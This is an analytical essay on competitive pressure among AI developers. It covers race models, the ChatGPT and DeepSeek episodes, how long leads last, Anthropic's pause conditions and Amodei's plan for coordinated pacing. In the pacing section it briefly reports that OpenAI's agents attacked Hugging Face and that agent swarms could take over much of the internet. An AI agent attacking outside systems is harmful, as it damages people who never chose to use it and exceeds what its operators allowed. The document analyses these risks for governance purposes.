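Arbel and Tokson write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that talk of a race with China can give "a convenient alibi" to labs that neglect safety. The two law professors also warn that believing in the race can make it real, because each side takes the other's extra investment as proof of it. The same could happen between two companies. If one speeds up because it overestimates a rival, it gives the rival a reason to speed up too, and the estimate may end up correct.

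### Whether knowing more would help

Formal models differ on whether developers would be more careful if they knew one another's true positions, as seems likely if wrong guesses cause haste.

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and each draws its capability at random between 0 and 2. The paper's formulas then give a disaster risk of zero if neither knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

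The reason is clearest for a team at the top of the capability range, because learning its rival's capability can only make it less cautious. Without that information, it takes every precaution, because it is almost certain to be ahead. If it learns that its rival is at 1.9, it cuts its safety to 0.1. If it learns that its rival is at 0.5, it can't become any safer, since it was already taking every precaution.

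The result reverses when enmity is low and capability counts for less. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk falls from 56% when each team knows only its own capability to 42% when each knows both. A lead of 0.5 is then enough for complete safety. A quarter of leaders have a lead that large, but without information about their rivals, they wouldn't know it was enough.

Much of this depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead lets luck affect the outcome. A number called decisiveness sets how reliably a better score leads to victory. At zero, both sides have an even chance whatever they do. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

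The history of the atomic bomb illustrates low decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra year of effort would help. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. Luck and oversight mattered too. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that Soviet scientists discovered before Enrico Fermi that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor, but failed to apply the discovery.

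When decisiveness is low, cutting precautions barely improves a team's chances, so two teams that know they are level have little reason to do it. Secrecy is then more dangerous than openness, because a team that can't see its rival's progress may wrongly think it is behind. Openness becomes more dangerous only when decisiveness is high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, the switch happens at a decisiveness of 6, where a team that scores 0.1 higher than its rival wins about 65% of the time.

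It is uncertain which side of that line AI falls on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, which fairly describes most new language models. If so, frontier developers may be in the conditions where learning that a rival is close does harm. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out in their summary that leading AI labs regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict. Labs have since become more secretive, so that observation is weaker evidence now. Emery-Xu and colleagues also caution against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

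In these two models, a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by choosing a lower level of safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, so they can also use information about rivals to catch a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly.

Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some fixed time after building it. Two firms are advancing only as fast as safety does, and one secretly switches to top speed. If safety advances at half of top speed and the lag is six months, the cheating firm gains a lead of three months' full-speed progress before its rival can react. A longer lag allows a bigger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

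At low levels of danger, pacing fails however short the lag, and at high levels it can survive any lag. At intermediate levels, it can last only if the lag is short enough. Racing by both firms is an equilibrium in all three cases, so even a short lag doesn't guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a developer could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, track its internal work.

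In that model, secrecy does harm by letting a firm cheat, even though neither firm is mistaken about its rival. The result is most relevant to developers trying to keep an agreement. The other two models better fit a leader deciding alone how long to test, but they leave open whether knowing how far along its rivals really are would make it more careful.

### ChatGPT and the rumour about Anthropic

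The clearest reported case of a rumour hastening an AI release is ChatGPT. In 2022 some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant" on its latest models, while co-founder John Schulman was reportedly working separately on a chat interface. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report based largely on people familiar with the events, officials at one point considered launching the chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 they heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, and one person remembered the change as "We got to ship this in two weeks." OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

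Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that weeks before ChatGPT's launch, the company's executives spent a whole meeting on whether to release it. He said people were not sure it was the right thing to do or worth their time, according to OODA Loop's summary of the interview, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*.

The rumour that Anthropic had a chatbot was true. The company trained the first version of Claude early in 2022 and, by its own later account, held it back to do safety research. If OpenAI misjudged anything, it was probably Anthropic's intentions, since a company that had already kept a chatbot to itself for months may not have been about to release it. But it isn't clear from the reporting how good Altman thought Claude was or when he expected it to be released, and he could have judged both correctly and still wanted to be first.

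It is also unclear how much caution OpenAI gave up. If March was a firm plan, the company lost about three and a half months of possible testing, but officials had only considered that date, and no account lists tests that OpenAI skipped. Staff didn't expect much from the launch. A press account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. According to the same account, many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had launched. People who think they are releasing a minor demonstration have little reason to delay it, whatever they believe about rivals.

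The people who told Reuters about Altman's reaction were anonymous. They spoke more than three years after the events, while OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to sell shares to the public. Their account of a sudden deadline is specific and fits the launch date, but it is weaker evidence than a message written in November 2022 would be.

Anthropic also couldn't see how far along OpenAI was, but it delayed releasing Claude. It launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT and then needed about three years to catch up, Daily Sabah reports. The claim that it waited for safety reasons rests on Anthropic's word, and a company less than two years old may have had other reasons for not launching a product. Still, the two companies faced similar uncertainty about each other and acted differently, so uncertainty alone can't explain their decisions. Anthropic's experience also gives any developer considering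 a similar delay a reason to assume the worst about how far along its rivals are.

### Underestimating DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI had said little about how it built o1, but that the release itself showed that the approach worked at scale, which had been the main question. Competitors then knew where to direct their efforts.

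DeepSeek's R1 surprised many people who had assumed that Chinese developers, short of advanced chips, were further behind. American technology shares fell sharply, and Meta reportedly set up war rooms of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques. Altman praised R1 in a post that month and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

Some of the alarm was exaggerated. Commentators repeated that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million, but DeepSeek's technical report gave that figure for only the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 from. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so it wasn't comparable with an American lab's whole budget. Comparing R1 with o1 also made OpenAI's lead look smaller than it was, because OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, in December.

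Altman knew about o3, and he wrote in his post that OpenAI would deliver much better models than R1. So he can't have thought that DeepSeek had overtaken OpenAI, yet he still brought releases forward. Pressure from customers and investors, who now had a cheaper alternative, explains that decision at least as well as a misjudgement of DeepSeek's position.

Google may have underestimated OpenAI in a similar way. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Google might have kept the design to itself if it had seen OpenAI as a serious threat, but AI researchers normally published their work at the time, so the decision to publish is weak evidence of what Google's executives thought about their rivals.

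A leader that underestimates a rival should be more relaxed until it discovers its mistake, and then it hurries. After a few surprises like R1, a developer might reasonably start to assume that rivals are further along than they appear, and so overestimate them.

### Bombers, missiles and a race without a rival

Historians can compare some Cold War guesses about rivals with the facts. In the mid-1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range bombers by about 1960, but the Soviets had fewer than 200. Meanwhile, the United States had increased production of its own bombers.

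During the missile gap, the United States also built as though it were behind when it was ahead. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans, who had 40, learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

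Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Khrushchev wanted to persuade the Americans that competing was hopeless, and that the boast failed because he never backed it up. A rival that can't check such a claim may prepare for the worst instead of giving up. But the buildup continued even after the United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Officials may have ordered some of them before 1961, but a number that large suggests that they had other reasons to build.

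The Americans made the opposite mistake with satellites. They knew the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed little priority in their own. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he made the delayed American project urgent. A launch attempt in December failed, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit at the end of January.

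Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979. Its rivals didn't know how far along it was, so they didn't start a race with it. Learning the truth about a rival can therefore set off a race as well as prevent one. The researchers chose these examples to match their model's predictions, so the examples illustrate the model but don't test it. The examples also concern how many weapons a country built or how soon it launched something, which is only loosely related to how long a developer tests a product.

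The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, is a closer parallel to the choice AI developers face. It began largely out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support the research, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to allow more time for calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that development came before safety partly because of uncertainty about Germany's progress.

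That uncertainty ended before the project did. In November 1944, Alsos, an Allied mission that followed the advancing armies to investigate German nuclear research, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Germany surrendered the following May, so even people who knew nothing of Alsos could then see that no German rival remained. The project continued at full speed and tested its first bomb in July. By then the team had calculated that the bomb was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller and others on the project stayed worried until the test was over.

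The unfinished war with Japan gave officials another reason to continue, but they weren't racing Japan to build a bomb. They had also spent enormous sums, and thousands of people had worked for years towards the test. Fear of a rival explains the hurry at the start of the Manhattan Project much better than the hurry at the end. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, the project's bomb design laboratory, left in late 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who resigned from the project for reasons of conscience.

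## Fear that the lead will not last

A developer that knew exactly how far ahead it was might still decide not to use its lead for caution, because the lead is shrinking. Some defend this decision by saying the lead is too short to improve safety. A company ten weeks ahead can't finish a year of alignment research in that time, so it would lose its place at the front by waiting and gain little. Others say that whoever took over the lead would be less careful. A company that believes this sees its own lead as a safety measure and building its next model faster as the cautious choice.

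These arguments predict different responses to a longer lead. A company that hurries because its lead is too short should become more careful if the lead grows to a year, but one that hurries to keep out a careless rival may keep hurrying as long as that rival is still trying to catch up.

### How long a lead lasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each AI model. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis records which released model had the highest score at any time since March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none led for as long as 100 days.

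The seven-week figure understates how long companies hold the lead, because the model that replaces the top one often comes from the same company. GPT-5 was on top for 61 days before GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model, replaced it. But no other company matched GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days after GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI's scores and dates allow the same calculation for several other leading models.

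| Leading model | First model from another company to match it | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 84 |
| o1 (OpenAI, December 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
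| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI, December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI, March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

Apart from GPT-4's, these leads run from about three weeks to three and a half months, with a median of 12 weeks. Some ended when a rival scored only slightly higher. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, though each score has a margin of error of several points. Epoch AI notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant differences.

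The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a little further back. Epoch AI estimates that their best models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, so there is no sign here that the gap is closing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a blog post that makes a similar comparison on a different index, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

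The gap also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. In coding, the gap may matter less than it used to. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

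A developer worried mainly about China has had a longer lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. So a developer that talks about its lead could mean 12 weeks or seven months, depending on which rival it has in mind.

These figures all describe released models. Anthropic had its first Mythos model in February 2026, but Epoch AI's list gives no score for that early version. OpenAI's models were at the top of the index that spring, though Anthropic may have had the internal lead. A company deciding how long to test a model would want to know how long its internal lead will last, and no public data measure that.

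### What a few months would buy

OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after the model finished training. Training ended in August 2022, about a year and a half before a rival released a better model. OpenAI still led for almost a year after the safety work, though it couldn't have known at the time that it would.

A developer with a typical lead today couldn't do the same. If it finished a model 12 weeks ahead of its rivals and then spent six months on safety, a competitor would probably release an equally good model about three months before the developer was ready to release its own.

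Testing times seem to have shrunk. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some models, compared with several months before. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Developers rarely publish how long they test, so the best clue for 2026 is how often they release models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex in February, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April. For GPT-5.5 to get the same six months of testing as GPT-4, OpenAI would have had to finish training it before GPT-5.2 came out, which is possible but unlikely. But successive models now resemble each other more than GPT-4 resembled its predecessor, so each may need less new testing.

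Some safety work takes longer than a short lead lasts. When Anthropic began its safety framework, it reassessed its models' dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024 it changed this to every six months, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. It has since begun publishing Risk Reports, its fullest assessments of how dangerous its models are, every three to six months. In that time, another developer may have taken the lead at least once. A 12-week lead is long enough to run existing tests carefully, but probably too short to develop better ones.

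Running existing tests for longer is still useful. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A company that skips two months of testing because that is too short for fundamental research overlooks what the tests could find.

The argument that a short lead isn't worth using for caution has another weakness. If the lead will be gone in 12 weeks whatever the company does, protecting it isn't worth much either. OpenAI lost the top place to Anthropic in February 2024 and to Google in November 2025, and regained it both times. The case for hurrying is stronger if a company can turn a temporary lead into something that lasts, such as users or money for more chips, or if the next model will settle the race for good, but a short lead doesn't imply either condition.

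### Why leads shrink

A follower knows which approach worked, as competitors did after OpenAI released o1, and it doesn't have to pay for the leader's failed experiments. Researchers also take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and in 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new superintelligence lab. California, where most of these companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Employees may not take documents, but they remember which ideas failed. Developers also publish some of their methods. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 and let anyone download the model, so others could copy the technique within weeks.

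Catching up also takes less computing power over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out in April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5, with almost the same score on Epoch AI's index (149.7 against 150.0). Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computation for training, a larger drop than the earlier trend would predict, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

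A follower can save more by training on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. It sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Producing a worked solution to a hard problem from scratch costs far more than copying one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both companies want tighter limits on Chinese competitors, so they have reasons to stress the problem, and neither accusation shows how much distillation helped those competitors catch up.

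Competitors need access to a model to distill it, so distillation can shorten a lead in released models but not in unreleased ones. Competitors also mostly can't learn that something works until a company shows it publicly. A company that wants a lasting lead therefore has a reason to hold back its best model, which would also give it time for testing. Because an early release helps others catch up, fear of losing the lead better explains why a company starts its next training run at once than why it releases its current model early.

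### Drivers, weightlifters and disk drives

Researchers have measured whether people take more risks when a rival is about to overtake them. The results are mixed, and much of the evidence is about people who are behind.

The closest match to the fear of losing a lead comes from NASCAR, an American stock-car racing championship. *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) examines its top series from 1990 to 2003. Drivers earn points over a season of about 30 races, so before each race they can see which rivals are close to them in the standings. For each driver, the study counted the lower-ranked rivals who were close enough on points to take his place, and it used crashes as a sign of risky driving. Drivers crashed more often when more rivals were close behind them, while rivals close ahead mattered less.

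This suggests that the threat of losing a position makes people more reckless than the chance of gaining one. The finding covers drivers throughout the rankings, most of whom weren't leading, but it is relevant to leaders because they can only be crowded from behind. Racing also resembles AI development in that a crash can take out other cars, so part of the danger falls on people who didn't choose it. Still, crashes are an imperfect measure of risk-taking, because a driver with many close rivals may crash more from nervousness.

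Genakos and Pagliero (2012) could separate intentions from results in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* because weightlifters have to announce each weight before they try to lift it. In international events, competitors get three attempts at each of two lifts, and a failed attempt doesn't count, so announcing a heavier weight is riskier. Competitors just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far back were more cautious. Leaders also failed more often than their ability would suggest, as if pressure affected their lifting but not their choice of weight.

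Businesses may behave differently from athletes. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, followed makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988 as they competed to fit more data on a disk. The firms that trailed the leader were the most likely to bring out a better drive. This helps explain why leads shrink, and if anything it suggests that leaders in that industry relaxed a little. But better disk drives aren't more dangerous, so the study measures speed in a setting where it didn't reduce safety.

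The weightlifters, the disk-drive makers, and the players who were ahead after playing Safe in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment therefore count against the idea that leaders are especially prone to hurry. The NASCAR drivers support it for leaders whose rivals are close. Frontier AI developers have much smaller leads than the experiment's players who were comfortably ahead, and they change places so often that most leaders were followers a few months earlier. So the leading developer may be behaving like an athlete in second place.

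### The less careful rival

The argument about careless rivals depends on how much worse the rival would be and how much a delay would help it, not on how long the lead is.

Suppose a leader could release a powerful system now with a 10% chance of disaster, or wait six months and cut the chance to 5%. A rival's system would carry a 30% chance of disaster. Releasing now would keep the rival from releasing its system, while waiting would give the rival a probability *p* of releasing first. The risk of waiting is then 5% × (1 − *p*) + 30% × *p*, which equals 10% when *p* is 20%. The leader should wait unless the delay gives the rival a greater chance than that.

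If the rival's system would carry only a 15% chance of disaster, the leader should wait unless the delay gives the rival more than a 50% chance of overtaking it. A leader that overestimates the danger from its rivals' systems will therefore hurry when it should wait. This mistake is easy to make because a company knows its own precautions in detail but learns about its rivals' mostly from their accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have each presented themselves as careful, and if each thinks it is more careful than the others, some of them must be wrong.

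The example also assumes that whoever gets there first wins for good. The lead has changed seventeen times in under two and a half years, so probably no release has yet secured it permanently. Some people expect AI to eventually improve itself so quickly that nobody can catch up, and for them the argument applies to the model that reaches that point. Until then, a company that lets a careless rival go first for a few weeks allows one more risky release but can still retake the lead.

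The belief that rivals are careless can also reinforce itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader has less room for safety when the second team's enmity is high, as it would be if that team thought the leader reckless. So when developers each tell their staff that the others can't be trusted, they justify their own speed and also make it harder for whichever of them is ahead to keep its lead safely.

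### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Anthropic has written the argument into its safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, makes the commitment depend on what competitors do.

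Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, where each party's choice makes sense but the combined result is bad for everyone. It argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

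Anthropic's condition for pausing is in an appendix about competitors. It applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic's working definition of such a model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. If the condition is met, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

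The appendix doesn't specify how many weeks or months count as a significant lead, and Anthropic decides whether it has one. Anthropic also has to find clear evidence about competitors that keep their best work secret. If the usual gap between companies is about 12 weeks, a rival will nearly always be close to having a similar model, so the condition will rarely hold. The policy would have had more effect in 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead, than in 2026.

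Under a different commitment, if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay if it has to. It makes no promise to delay if a close competitor is careless, which is the case people worry about most. If a competitor has only a better individual safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

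In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, a change it described as mostly a clarification. In the July version, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix doesn't require it. This wording leaves the choice to Anthropic, so the addition makes a pause easier to defend, but outsiders can't check whether it makes one more likely.

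There is a reason other than competition to drop an absolute promise to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic's old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A promise to stop can therefore make a company less honest about whether it should stop. But removing the promise also removes the one thing that would have forced Anthropic to slow down while a rival was close.

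### Slowing down together

A company that would fall behind if it paused alone might still slow down if its rivals did too. Amodei makes this case in his September 2026 essay. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But today's models misbehave in ways worth studying.

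Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. AI progress has been speeding up since the summer because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period is longer than most of the leads in the table, so the company ahead today may not be the one with the dangerous model, and its restraint alone would not help much.

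His plan has three steps, and only the first is something a company can do by itself:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they let AI progress without checks.
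3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China, that both sides can verify.

The evaluators come first because companies have little reason to trust a rival's promise to go slowly if nobody can check whether the rival is keeping it. If every company slows down by the same amount, their order stays the same, and Amodei says developers would get time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A leader that fears losing its place can accept that, though it might refuse to pause alone.

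Chinese developers have been about seven months behind American ones on average. If American companies took the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, they would probably lose their lead unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. Without an agreement with China or the chip export limits that Amodei supports, an American slowdown could last only a few months before companies again feared a less careful rival.

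An agreement among companies could also conflict with American competition law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing exemptions for joint research protect such an agreement only partly. Amodei therefore prefers regulation, which would reach companies that refuse to cooperate (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*).

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed a scheme in which developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities and resume only when they meet safety thresholds. Versions of the scheme range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law. In July 2026, employees of several frontier laboratories wrote in an open letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government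 to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The leaders of rival developers OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's plan, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The US and Chinese governments each fear losing the race to the other.

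Critics see self-interest in the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it. The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel, because strict rules would be easier for large companies to meet than for new ones. A leader would keep its lead if everyone slowed down, so it would have a reason to ask for a slowdown whether or not it was sincere. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators before anyone else had to is some evidence of sincerity, though it is a much smaller sacrifice than a delay.

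### Pulling rivals along

Staying ahead of careless rivals can also make them faster. A leading model shows competitors what is possible, gives them something to copy and helps them persuade investors to fund the attempt. Anthropic's chief executive accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The race to the top "works better if you are the leading company", writes Amodei (2026), but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says the aim is to show that careful practices are possible, so that recruits and customers demand them elsewhere. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

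Amodei adds in a footnote that this mechanism still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the laboratories, uses this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) to argue that if Anthropic can raise standards from second place, or level with the leader, then moving to the front adds speed to the race for a smaller gain in safety. He also thinks the standards Anthropic is pulling others towards are far too low, which makes the tradeoff worse. Amodei answers that his company has several times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to do what it thought right. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

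It is hard to measure how much Anthropic has sped up the field. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it didn't wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A year later Claude 3 Opus became the first model to pass GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and the lead, which GPT-4 had held for almost a year, began to change hands every few weeks. OpenAI and Google were already training their next models, so the lead would probably have started changing hands without Claude.

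## Competition for users and the timing of releases

Amodei's idea of a race to the top relies on customers preferring careful companies. But customers also prefer whichever company has the best model today, which gives a developer a reason to hurry even if it expects to stay ahead of its rivals and trusts their precautions.

### How a lead becomes an early launch

Suppose a developer finishes training a model that its rivals will need 12 weeks to match. If it tests the model for four weeks before release, it can sell the best model available for eight weeks, compared with only four if it tests for eight. The leader therefore loses sales by testing longer, even if it is sure that its next model will also be ahead.

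Companies value those weeks partly because they expect some of the new customers to stay. Reviewers pay more attention to the first product with a new ability than to the second. Some people keep using the chatbot they tried first out of habit. Businesses build software around one company's model and adjust their instructions until the answers are reliable, work they would have to repeat with another supplier. If these ties last, a head start of a few weeks could bring in revenue for years, which investors also notice.

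Developers also choose launch dates with rivals in mind. Google shows its new products at a conference every May, so a competitor that launches the day before can take some of the attention. Once a company has invited the press and briefed its partners, moving the date is expensive and embarrassing.

When the release date is fixed, delays mostly cut into testing, because testing comes last. If a developer plans eight weeks of tests and training runs three weeks late, the testers have five weeks left. Customers can't see that a test is missing, though they would notice an unfinished feature.

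In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that market forces give companies a reason to prevent accidents that hurt their own customers, but too little reason to prevent catastrophes that fall on other people. For example, a chatbot that gives bad answers loses users, but if a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the harm falls on people who never chose to use it. A company in a hurry is therefore likely to be more tempted to cut tests for dangerous abilities than tests of accuracy.

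The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by international experts, warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The 2025 edition noted that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking. It also noted that a risky release can damage a company's reputation, which gives companies a long-term reason to be careful.

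### A model of release timing

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer-reviewed, models two firms that start developing an AI system at the same time and choose when to release it. More development time makes the system better and safer, but each extra month helps less than the one before. The firm that releases first gets a larger market share, and both firms value early profits more than late ones.

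A firm without a rival waits to release its system until it is improving too slowly to justify putting off the profits. When two firms compete, each wants to release just before the other, so the first release moves earlier, to the point where going first with a poor system is no more profitable than following with a good one.

In Qi's main example, the first firm takes 70% of the market, and profits lose about 10% of their value with each unit of time. Quality starts at 0 and approaches 1, while harm starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Qi's formulas give these results:

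| Case | Release time | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release when two firms compete | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| One firm with no rival | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| Best for society | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.005 |

Almost nine tenths of the gap between release times of 0.38 and 2.64 comes from firms rushing to release first, and the rest comes from firms ignoring the harm to other people. Even a small advantage from going first causes a rush. If the first firm gets 55% of the market instead of 70%, it still releases at about 1.05, while a firm with no rival waits more than twice as long.

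Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, but the example's numbers don't support this. If its rival releases at 0.38, a firm earns a profit of about 0.15 by releasing at the same time and about 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and accepting 30% of the market. One firm should therefore release early and the other should wait. Qi cites a burst of releases by four companies in November 2025 as confirmation, but the model doesn't predict bursts when solved correctly.

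The paper is also inconsistent about leaders, since Qi argues in one place that the faster firm rushes more and in another that a firm with a large jump in capability should wait longer. The formula behind the first claim compares the faster firm's profit from leading with the slower firm's profit from following, a choice neither firm faces. A leader needs to know when its rival would find it worthwhile to release first. If the rival develops at half the leader's speed, that moment comes at about 0.62, so the leader can safely wait until then. A lead in this model therefore allows a little extra caution, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

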